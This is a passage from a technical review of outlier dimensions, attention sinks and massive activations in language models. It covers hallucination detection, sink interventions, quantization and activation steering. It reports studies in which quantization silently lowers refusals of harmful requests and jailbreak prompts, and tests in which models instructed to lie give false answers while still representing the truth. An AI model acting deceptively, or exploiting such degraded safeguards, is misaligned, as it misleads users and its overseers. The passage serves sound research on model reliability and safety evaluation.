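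The researchers tested four models on seven datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations, with scores from 0.757 to 0.896. The results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, are typical:

| Dataset | SinkProbe | Best other attention-based detector |
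|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.811 ± 0.036 | 0.841 ± 0.063 |
| UMWP (math) | 0.876 ± 0.011 | 0.866 ± 0.017 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.849 ± 0.008 | 0.837 ± 0.009 |
| NQ-Open | 0.787 ± 0.026 | 0.782 ± 0.022 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.783 ± 0.014 |
| TriviaQA | 0.878 ± 0.008 | 0.866 ± 0.009 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.821 ± 0.052 | 0.811 ± 0.030 |

Most of these margins are no larger than the variation between test folds, shown after the ± sign. Binkowski and colleagues also report the best result from nine values of k for each combination, but did this for only two of the six rival detectors. That difference could account for part of such small gains. Their more useful result may be that the rivals also partly measure sink scores. One of them uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from attention weights, and each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself.

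The labels measure correctness, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception counts as hallucinating. GPT-4.1 compared most answers with a reference answer, and a program checked the GSM8K answers. The researchers also dropped responses that contained no explicit answer, which could include honest admissions of ignorance. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEvalQA, they excluded 2,468 of 10,000 responses as too long or impossible to verify.

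### Why a detector doesn't establish a cause

Binkowski and colleagues interpret strong sinks as a sign that the model has moved from using its input to a compressed computation dominated by prior knowledge. This could explain errors on questions about a supplied passage. It fits TriviaQA less well, because correct answers to its general-knowledge questions also have to come from what the model learned in training.

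The same association could also arise if a difficult question both strengthened the sinks and led to a wrong answer. Or the error could come first, because many lower-ranked sinks lie in the generated answer and their scores depend on text that is already wrong. The researchers describe sink scores as correlational and suggest manipulating sinks to see whether hallucinations decrease.

A rival detector has the same limitation. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from uniform:

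divergence = ln T − H

H is the entropy of the attention weights. The average divergence over the answer's tokens predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.835 in Llama-3.2-3B. Answer length alone did little better than chance. In a separate ablation, using each head's maximum instead of its average lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. Van Dijk concludes that the signal doesn't come from a few attention spikes.

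That seems to contradict SinkProbe, but the maximum was taken over steps in the answer, and a sink is present at every step. If one of 100 tokens receives 90% of the attention and the rest share the remainder equally, the divergence is about 3.8, and the maximum possible is 4.6. A steady sink would therefore raise the average, and both detectors may respond to it. Removing the 50 most important heads from the detector's inputs didn't reduce AUROC either, but the language model still used those heads to write its answers. The test therefore shows that the information is redundant, but gives no evidence about what causes errors.

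*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) tested causation by switching off selected attention heads while five vision-language models generated answers. Removing heads identified as driving hallucination lowered the hallucination rate, and removing heads identified as resisting it raised the rate. Removing the same number of random heads left the rate near its original level. The experiment tested whole heads rather than sinks.

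### Changing the sink token

In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) tried to use the attention sink at the first token to keep supplying a model with information from its prompt. They first replaced the token's value vector with an average of the prompt's embeddings, and the model produced meaningless text. One likely reason is that attention heads give this token much of their attention because its value vector is small, so a vector of ordinary size would dominate their outputs.

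The final method lets the first token gather information from the prompt at about every fifth layer and leaves the computation for other tokens unchanged. The main reported result is a gain of 21.6 percentage points over step-by-step prompting for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Step-by-step prompting did badly on this test, however, and compared with asking directly, accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 79.8%. It hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B and fell slightly in MiniCPM3-4B. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in an image, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 85.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but by less than a point in two Gemma models.

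This is causal evidence that adding information at the sink can improve answers, but it doesn't show that the original sinks caused the errors. The intervention barely changed attention to the first token, so it didn't improve answers by weakening the sink, which is the mechanism SinkProbe's account of hallucination might suggest.

Shi and colleagues weakened the sink by zeroing some coordinates of the sink token's vector before each attention block, starting from the layer where the massive activation forms. They chose the coordinates with the largest normalization weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10% of the coordinates changed MMLU accuracy from 53.8% to 54.3%, so moderately weakening the sink this way did not harm the model's factual answers. Zeroing all the coordinates, which removes the token's contribution entirely, reduced accuracy to 27.7%, close to chance. Performance also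 dropped substantially when they chose the coordinates with the largest activations instead.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists opposing methods for reducing hallucination, mostly in models that process images. Some shift attention from sinks to informative parts of the image, while others preserve or use sinks. The survey also describes attacks that trigger hallucinations by altering images to create extra sinks. Sinks can evidently affect correctness, but reducing attention to them does not always make answers more accurate.

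### Massive values in queries and keys

Another kind of extreme value occurs in the query and key vectors that attention heads use to compute attention scores. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) call an entry massive if its overall size across the prompt is more than five times the average for its head. These entries are not coordinates of the residual stream, so they don't meet any of the three definitions of outlier dimensions.

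Massive values appear in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The massive values cluster in the pairs that rotate most slowly and therefore depend least on position. They are absent from value vectors, and from models such as GPT-2 and OPT that don't use this encoding.

Jin and colleagues replaced the massive values with averages while the model read the prompt, then let it write its answer normally. As a control, they altered the smallest values. A selection of the results for Llama3-8B shows a much larger effect on tasks that depend on the prompt than on stored facts:

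| Task | Unmodified | Massive values replaced | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Finding a passkey in a short text | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about sports | 95.0% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

The researchers conclude that massive values matter mainly for knowledge supplied in the prompt. But some of the difference probably comes from general damage to the model. A film review is either positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 11% and its output became very repetitive, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Longer prompts also expose more tokens to the intervention, which could make the prompt-based tasks look more dependent on massive values than they are.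 The control is weak too, because moving a very small value to the average barely changes the vector.

The result most relevant to honesty comes from a test in which the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. One prompt contained the statement that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, followed by a question about whether it was still in the United States. Unmodified models scored about 50%, while models with their massive values replaced scored well above that. Jin and colleagues infer that the modified models could no longer process the misleading text and relied on stored knowledge instead.

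So a shift from input to stored knowledge, which Binkowski and colleagues associate with hallucination, improved accuracy here because the input was false. This isn't a gain in honesty, because the unmodified model may have accepted the premise that geography had changed, and a model that can't read a false claim isn't resisting pressure to repeat it. The 50% score is also ambiguous, because a model that always answered "no" would also score 50% if half of the correct answers were "no".

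### The missing honesty experiment

No published study appears to have removed outlier dimensions and measured the effect on deception or on honesty in the sense used here. Macocco and colleagues used random coordinates as a control but measured next-word accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and refusals.

The missing experiment needs questions for which there is good evidence of what the model represents as true. Researchers could keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and for which the output of a truthfulness probe, trained on other topics, matches the model's answer. They would then ask these questions again under pressure to answer falsely, for instance with instructions to protect a company's reputation. The model's honesty rate is the share of its answers that still match what it represents as true.

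Next, they would replace the outlier coordinates with their averages, computed from equal numbers of neutral and pressured prompts so that the new values don't indicate which kind of prompt the model received. The three kinds of outlier need separate tests. A massive activation at a fixed start-of-text token already equals its average, so replacing it would change nothing. Last-layer outlier dimensions favor common words and could shift answers between "yes" and "no" for reasons unrelated to honesty, so each word should be the truthful answer to half the questions.

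*Think Before You Lie* (2026) proposes that deceptive outputs are easily destabilized, while honest ones occupy a larger and more stable region of a model's possible answers. If so, almost any disturbance could make a model more honest, so experiments on outlier dimensions need random controls that match both the number of coordinates replaced and the size of the disturbance.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a different intervention against a size-matched control. On 116 prompts that a model already answered truthfully, removing the direction of the true answer's token eliminated the truth from 99 responses, while removing a random direction of equal size eliminated it from 3. The model still wrote well-formed sentences after the targeted removal.

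After each intervention, researchers would rerun the probe, the neutral questions and a test of ordinary text prediction. The probe should exclude the replaced coordinates, because otherwise the intervention would change its readings directly.

Suppose the model is honest in 60% of pressured answers, and replacing its outliers raises this to 75%. If the random controls also raise it to about 75%, the outliers have no special role. If the controls leave it near 60%, and the probe readings, neutral answers and text prediction all stay the same, the outliers influence whether the model reports what it represents. If accuracy on neutral questions falls, that would suggest the replacement damaged the model generally. Reliably distinguishing 75% from 70% would take more than 1,000 questions per condition, or fewer if the analysis compares answers to the same question across conditions.

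## What compressed models and models without outliers show

Some engineering choices change outlier dimensions, or how precisely a model handles them, for reasons unrelated to refusals or honesty. Quantization adds rounding errors, which outliers can make much worse, and several newer designs keep massive activations small throughout training. Researchers can therefore compare existing models as a natural experiment, but the comparison shows what outliers do only if the models differ in little else.

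### How quantizers handle outliers

A quantizer can keep a large value from spoiling the precision of smaller ones by storing the outliers in more bits, as Dettmers and colleagues did. It can also move part of an outlier's scale into the weights. Dividing coordinate j by a number s, and multiplying every weight that reads it by s, leaves the product unchanged:

(xⱼ / s) · (s · wⱼ) = xⱼ · wⱼ

Suppose a block receives the activations 60, 0.5 and −0.8. Simple 8-bit rounding turns the two small values into 0.47 and −0.94. Dividing the 60 by 30 before rounding reduces it to 2 and brings the rounding errors in the small values below 0.005. The weights that multiply the outlier must then be 30 times larger to compensate, which makes them harder to round.

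Chen and colleagues list SmoothQuant and AWQ among the methods that rescale outliers. AWQ compresses only the weights, and it uses rescaling to protect the weights that multiply large activations. Other methods, such as QuaRot and SpinQuant, rotate the residual stream so that no coordinate is much larger than the others.

### Rotating the outliers away

A rotation is a matrix R with RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. It changes a vector's coordinates but not its length. For example, one rotation of four coordinates turns (1000, 1, −1, 2) into (501, 498, 500, 501). The outlier is gone, yet multiplying by Rᵀ recovers the original vector exactly.

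Rotating the whole residual stream requires four changes to a model that uses RMSNorm. G is the diagonal matrix of learned normalization weights, also called gains.

| Part of the model | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | e | R e |
| Weights that write to the residual stream | W_out | R W_out |
| Weights that read from the residual stream | W_in, after gains G | W_in G Rᵀ, with all gains set to 1 |
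| Unembedding matrix | U, after final gains G | U G Rᵀ, with all gains set to 1 |

The gains have to move out of RMSNorm because they scale each original coordinate by a different amount, and applying them after a rotation would scale the wrong directions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* points out that a linear layer follows every RMSNorm and that its weights can absorb the gains.

Without gains, RMSNorm computes N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖. A rotation preserves length, so N(Rh) = R N(h). Suppose a block receives Rh where it used to receive h. Its reading weights then compute

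W_in G Rᵀ · R N(h) = W_in G N(h)

The result is the same as in the original model, and so are all the queries, keys, values and neuron activations that follow. The rotated writing weights then output R F(h) instead of F(h), so the new residual stream is Rh + R F(h) = R(h + F(h)). The next block therefore also receives the original vector rotated by R, and the same argument applies. At the end, the unembedding matrix undoes the rotation and produces the original logits. LayerNorm also subtracts each vector's mean, but this step is linear and can be merged into the writing weights beforehand.

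A rotation can spread the first token's values of 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B over all 4,096 coordinates. If the rotation's entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, every coordinate of the rotated vector has a magnitude near 64 or 16. None exceeds 100, so the model no longer has massive activations by Sun and colleagues' definition. Its answers, refusals and confidence stay the same, apart from tiny numerical errors.

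Behavior therefore depends on directions, not on a single coordinate being large. In ordinary models, a few important directions happen to line up with coordinates. Zeroing coordinate 2533 ruins LLaMA2-7B because it removes one of these directions. In the rotated model, the same direction is a mix of all 4,096 coordinates, and removing it would do the same damage.

A rotation also doesn't repair the distorted comparisons described earlier, because it preserves the cosine between any two directions and the variance along each one. Cosines computed after whitening stay the same too, but those computed after standardization change, because standardization rescales each coordinate separately. A conclusion that holds only after standardization may therefore depend on the model's coordinate system.

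### Refusals after quantization

Rotation leaves a model's behavior unchanged only until rounding begins. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested refusals in compressed versions of six models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to about 7 billion parameters. Some versions used GGUF, a file format for running models locally, at several levels of compression. Others were compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error. A language model judged whether each response to a harmful request was a refusal.

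| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K (6-bit) | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

Formats with nominally the same number of bits had very different effects on refusals. Q4_K_M, a common choice for laptops, barely changed refusals in any of the six models, while AWQ and GPTQ changed them by more than 50 points in the worst cases. AWQ is designed to protect weights that multiply large activations, but that evidently doesn't guarantee stable refusals.

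Ordinary quality tests could miss these changes. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B had a refusal rate 68 points lower than the original's on a separate measure, but it scored more than 8 points higher on similarity to reference answers. Kadadekar found nine cases in which refusals fell by at least 10 points while quality held steady or improved.

The refusal direction hardly changes under compression. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the refusal directions before and after 8-bit and AWQ compression. Kadadekar's cosines were all above 0.97 and did not predict which versions lost refusals.

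Such high cosines can be misleading if an outlier dominates both directions, though this seems less of a problem at the token where refusal is determined. Even if quantization preserves a direction, it can change how far a request moves the activations along it, so the model's behavior may still change.

### Real rounding error and random error

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits introduces one particular set of errors, but many other changes to the weights would be just as large. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (November 2026) tested whether refusals in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters depend on the specific errors or only on their size.

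In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the other, the model responded to 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, with no supplied opening. Qwen2.5-3B changed significantly in the first test and Llama-3.2-3B in the second. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either.

The 4-bit model uses W + E, where W is a weight matrix and E is its rounding error. Kaya built six random controls for each of the two affected models, three by shuffling the errors within small groups of weights and three by replacing them with Gaussian noise of the same size. Another control, W − E, reversed the sign of every error. The table shows changes in how often the models complied, in percentage points.

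| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The real errors made Qwen more compliant and Llama less compliant. The effects of random errors averaged close to zero, although single random versions of Llama moved by up to 7 points in either direction. The effects of the reversed errors weren't significant on their own, but they differed clearly from those of the real errors. Kaya also scaled the errors from half to twice their real size, and the effects grew roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that the changes in Qwen and Llama come from the pattern of the rounding errors and not just their size.

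Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose 5.7 points, so its lower compliance did not make it better at recognizing harm. At half the real error, its compliance had already fallen 5.8 points while the likelihood it gave to ordinary text had barely changed, so a perplexity check would probably miss the drop.

Results also vary between compressed versions with the same name. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original model, while Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant change in refusals. The two studies used different prompts and measured refusal differently, so a result for "4-bit AWQ" applies only to the version and prompts tested.

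Kaya also checked the refusal direction. In both affected models, the real errors moved activations along it as expected, toward compliance in Qwen and toward refusal in Llama. But several versions moved almost as far with no change in behavior, so this shift didn't reliably predict refusals either.

### Calibration after quantization

Measurements of calibration are similarly mixed. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, compared 4-bit and full-precision versions of eight models on nine benchmarks. Depending on the quantization method, the 4-bit versions had higher expected calibration error in 58 to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, and lower accuracy in 76 to 85%.

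Yang and colleagues also explain why uncertain answers change most easily. Rounding changes the top answer when it raises the runner-up's score relative to the top answer's by more than the original gap between them. That gap is ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, when the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and 2.94 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which 4-bit GPTQ had the largest effect on questions where the original model was unsure.

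Very small models can become much more overconfident when compressed. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), the calibration error of a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 0.182 to 0.332 at 4 bits, because its accuracy dropped while its confidence in the chosen answer did not. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the error rose only from 0.240 to 0.284. Much of the overconfidence came from the order of the answer options. Averaging each 4-bit model's probabilities over four orders reduced the errors to 0.087 and 0.086.

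Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found smaller and less consistent effects in models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. Quantizing to 4 bits usually lowered average confidence slightly. Calibration stayed the same or got worse in two Qwen models, but tended to improve in Mistral-7B. In one of the largest changes, 4-bit quantization lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy by 14% and its confidence by 13% on a test of toxic language, so the average gap between the two barely changed.

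The 8-bit models used Dettmers and colleagues' method, which keeps outlier features in 16 bits, but 8-bit Phi-2 still lost 17% in accuracy on film reviews. Protecting the outliers therefore doesn't prevent every large error, and a change after quantization can come from the rest of the network.

### Truthful answers after quantization

For truthfulness, the closest evidence comes from Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?* They asked models to label statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements as true or false. Most 4-bit models stayed within a few points of the original, with one clear exception:

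| Model | Version | Accuracy, single statements | Accuracy, two statements joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16-bit | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AWQ, 4-bit | 94.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.9% | 93.4% |

As with refusals, the number of bits doesn't predict the result. AWQ lowered Qwen's accuracy on the combined statements by 18 points, while GPTQ raised it slightly. Heavier compression was riskier. One 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 68.5% accuracy on single statements and to chance on negated ones.

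On TruthfulQA, the share of answers Llama-3.1-8B wrote that were truthful fell from 60.1% to 59.6% after compression with AWQ and to 59.2% with GPTQ. These drops are small, but the benchmark measures agreement with known facts rather than honesty.

Fu and colleagues came closer to testing honesty by adding instructions such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." Many answers then became false, but probes in the upper layers could still separate true from false statements with nearly 100% accuracy. The full-precision models were also easily swayed, although the abstract presents this as a vulnerability of quantized models. The probe results for Llama-3.1-8B were nearly identical at 16 bits and with 4-bit AWQ, so the experiment gives little evidence that quantization makes a model less willing to report what it represents as true. A model that lies on request may also just be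 following instructions.

### Isolating the outliers' share of the error

None of these audits shows that outliers caused the changes, because quantization rounds nearly all the large weight matrices. AWQ and GPTQ don't round activations at all, so the outliers themselves keep their precision. Outliers can still matter by multiplying errors in the weights. If a block reads a vector x with weights W + E, its i-th output changes by

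Σ_{j in O} Eᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σ_{j not in O} Eᵢⱼ xⱼ

where O is the set of outlier coordinates. A change in refusals could come from either sum.

At the first token in LLaMA2-7B, the first sum should dominate. As calculated earlier, before the gains apply, the normalized vector's largest coordinate is about 55 and a typical one is 0.004. An error of 0.01 in a weight contributes 0.55 if that weight multiplies the largest coordinate, but only 0.00004 if it multiplies a typical one. Since the first token's vector is the same for every prompt, the error would shift its key and value vectors by the same amount every time. Quantization could therefore change how strongly heads use the attention sink, which might change refusals. At the token that determines whether the model refuses, no coordinate dominates, so errors in the weights for thousands of ordinary coordinates could matter more.

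Kaya's random controls can't distinguish these explanations, because shuffling changes both the errors that multiply outliers and the errors that multiply ordinary coordinates. A follow-up could apply Llama's real rounding errors only to the weights that read outlier coordinates, and then only to the other weights. If the first test reproduced most of the 10-point drop in compliance, and random errors of equal size in the same weights did not, outliers would be a likely part of the cause. If the second test reproduced most of the drop, outliers would not be needed to explain it.

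### Models with smaller massive activations

Quantization leaves the underlying network intact, but changes to a model's design or training can stop large activations from forming. For example, in the 7-billion-parameter model from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, putting the token-dependent gates described earlier on every attention channel reduced the peak activation from 3,818 to 202 without worsening perplexity.

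A learned sink term gives attention another place to put unused weight. It adds a learned number b for each head to the denominator of the softmax:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

Here sᵢ is the attention score for token i. The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, so a head can output almost nothing without attending to the first token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink term like this, yet Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. The peak was in the output of a feed-forward block, not in the residual stream, but it shows that a learned sink term doesn't guarantee small activations.

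Outlier-safe pretraining changes how a model learns, for example by rescaling its weights or using a different optimizer. Rotating a finished model leaves its behavior unchanged, but rotating it before training could lead to a different model, because the Adam optimizer treats each coordinate separately. Ordinary training settings also affect the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter model, turning off weight decay raised it to 12,275, and training on twice as much text lowered it to 1,848.

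Among released models, Chen and colleagues found low peak activations in the Qwen3.5 family, from 122 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version to roughly 1,850 in the 27-billion-parameter one. By comparison, Qwen3-32B reached 35,328 and Gemma-3-27B reached 696,320. In the only two pairs compared, models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size.

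Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model that alternates standard attention with linear attention, which stores earlier tokens in a fixed-size summary. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that large activations in such models peak just before each standard attention layer and often shrink in between. In hybrids where one layer in twelve uses standard attention, the peaks occurred there in at least 99.4% of cases. Output gates on the standard attention layers made the peaks much smaller but didn't eliminate the pattern, which also appears in Qwen3.5.

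Smaller activation peaks can still be important. In a set of research hybrid models, Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates at the input to each standard attention layer, and average accuracy fell by 22 to 64% relative to the intact models. As in other deletion experiments, some of that drop may occur because the deletion gives later layers abnormal inputs. Still, a low maximum activation doesn't by itself show that a model works without outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next, for example, has no massive activations but still has an outlier coordinate.

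### What a matched comparison could establish

These studies measured activation size, perplexity, accuracy and retrieval of information from text. No published study appears to have compared refusals, calibration or truthfulness between a model whose massive activations are small and a matched ordinary model. Comparing Qwen3.5 with Qwen3 wouldn't isolate the effect of massive activations, because the two families differ in architecture and possibly in training.

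One existing comparison holds the architecture fixed: Chen and colleagues measured Qwen2.5 before and after instruction tuning, which normally includes training to refuse harmful requests. The peak activation stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7-billion one. In the 32-billion-parameter model it fell from 30,848 to 22,144, mainly because of changes in late layers. A model can evidently learn to refuse without a large change in its massive activations, though the new behavior may still rely on the ones already there.

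Several designs in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* would make a good starting point for a better test. Their peaks differ by a factor of about 40, while perplexity and the share of heads with sinks stay similar:

| Design of the 7-billion-parameter model | Peak activation | Heads with sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Fixed learned gate for each head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
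| Extra normalization of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra output normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |

These are base models, so researchers would first have to post-train them all in the same way. They could then measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests, expected calibration error, and honesty under pressure. Repeating each design with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

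If the model with a peak of 92 behaved like the standard one, very large activations would not be necessary for normal refusals, calibration or honesty. They could still matter in existing models, whose later layers have adapted to them. A model with a small peak in its middle layers may still have outlier dimensions in its last layer, so researchers would have to count those separately.

A difference in behavior would be harder to interpret, because each design also changes normalization or attention. If overconfidence rose steadily with the peak across all four designs, massive activations would become a more plausible cause. Researchers could then test this by changing the activations directly in each trained model.

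## Whether steering through outlier dimensions is safe

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream at one or more layers. Outlier dimensions are a few coordinates with a large influence on the output, which makes them attractive for steering but also makes side effects likely. The main evidence in favor of steering through them is a small gain on multiple-choice questions, and nobody seems to have measured the effects on calibration or honesty.

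### What one large push does to the rest of the vector

If a vector of 4,096 coordinates has a root mean square of 1, its squared values add up to 4,096. Adding 100 to one ordinary coordinate raises that sum to about 14,100 and the root mean square to about 1.86. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the new root mean square, so the other 4,095 shrink by about 46%, even though the user meant to change only one.

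| Added to one coordinate | Root mean square afterwards | Shrinkage of all other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 30 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.86 | 46% |
| 300 | 4.79 | 79% |

When the steering strength rises from 10 to 30, the push triples but the shrinkage grows about eightfold. A harmless result at low strength therefore doesn't show that a higher strength is safe.

An 86% increase is also far outside a model's normal range. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the length of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream vectors on questions from TruthfulQA. After the first three layers, the length's standard deviation was 1.7% to 8.0% of its average, so an 86% increase is more than ten standard deviations.

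The shrinkage affects every later layer until some block cancels the push. If the push is still present at the final normalization and the unembedding matrix gives that coordinate no weight, all logits shrink by 46%. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top token's probability would fall from 84% to 65%.

Concentrating the push in one coordinate doesn't make this worse. Changing all 4,096 coordinates by about 1.6 each also adds a vector of length 100, and if that vector is perpendicular to the original, the overall size rises by the same 86%. The effect is smaller when the coordinate already holds a massive activation. If it starts at 1,000, adding 100 shrinks the other coordinates by only 9%, and subtracting 100 enlarges them by 11%.

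A user could try to avoid these effects by restoring the vector's original length after steering. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the steered vector as

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here r is the original length, s is the steering direction, and v is the direction of the rest of the vector. The number γ sets how closely the result aligns with s, and β sets the change in length. Simple classifiers could recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from a vector's direction alone, but did little better than chance when given only its length.

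Length still affected the quality of the text. At the strongest setting, γ = 0.7, a vector 20% longer than the original always gave lower perplexity than one of the original length. A modest increase in length sometimes cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length leaves room for other information. The next normalization removes any uniform scaling of the vector, so the benefit probably comes from making the outputs of later blocks smaller relative to it. The push of 100 in the first example corresponds to γ = 0.84, which is stronger than anything they tested.

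### Deleting one coordinate at every layer

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, measured how much a model depends on each coordinate. For each coordinate, they set its value to zero at every layer and tested the model on 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Within each subject, they ranked the coordinates by how far accuracy fell. The table shows average accuracy across subjects.

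| Coordinate set to zero | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most harmful | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| Second most harmful | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| 10th | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| 100th | 54.3% | 72.0% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the harm, because Roh and colleagues used the same 50 questions to identify the worst coordinate and to measure its effect. The 2.3-point drop for Gemma's 100th coordinate is about one question per subject, and some of the model's 2,304 coordinates would produce a drop that large by chance. But the large drops are real. When they instead used separate questions to choose the coordinate with the largest activations, zeroing it still lowered the score by 11.4 points in Gemma and 37.6 in Qwen.

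Qwen's score of 22.0% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. So the test measures general breakdown as well as lost knowledge. The test also replaced activations with zeros, whereas replacing massive activations with their averages was harmless in the experiments described earlier.

In Gemma, coordinate 334 ranked first by size in all four subjects that Roh and colleagues describe in detail, so it can't be specific to any one of them. They interpret large coordinates as specific to particular subjects, and this one reaches 147 at the word "biology". But its average magnitude in biology questions is already 115, and it reaches about 2,044 at the start-of-text token.

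The evidence of specialization is better for lower-ranked coordinates. Zeroing the third-largest coordinate for a subject lowered the score in that subject by 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 points when the coordinate came from a randomly chosen other subject.

### Steering only the large coordinates

The researchers then tested whether large coordinates are good places to steer. For each subject, they subtracted the average activation on questions that the model answered wrongly from the average on questions it answered correctly. They added the result v to the residual stream, either in full or only at the k coordinates with the largest activations:

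h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v)

Here α is the steering strength, and m is 1 for the selected coordinates and 0 for the others. In Gemma-2-2B, steering the selected coordinates raised average accuracy by 3.09 points, and steering the whole vector raised it by 1.51. Steering the selected coordinates did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5, and equally well in 18.

This result is weaker than it looks. Each subject had only 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by 2 points and can decide whether the subject counts as a win. Roh and colleagues also reported only the best result for each subject, and they tried 50 combinations of k and α for the selected coordinates but only 10 strengths for the whole vector.

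Trying more settings raises the best score even if steering does nothing useful. If each setting changed accuracy only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 independent settings would show an average gain of 3.1 points, and the best of 50 would show 4.5. This 1.4-point difference is close to the observed difference of 1.6. In practice, similar settings give similar answers, so the effect of the extra search is probably smaller than this.

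A fairer comparison keeps k the same for every subject, so that both methods have 10 settings to choose from:

| Coordinates steered | Average gain | Better than whole vector | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 points | 20 subjects | 16 | 21 |
| 300 | 1.86 points | 19 subjects | 12 | 26 |
| 500 | 2.07 points | 21 subjects | 11 | 25 |

Steering with 500 coordinates outperforms whole-vector steering by 0.56 points, or about 16 of 2,850 questions. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time.

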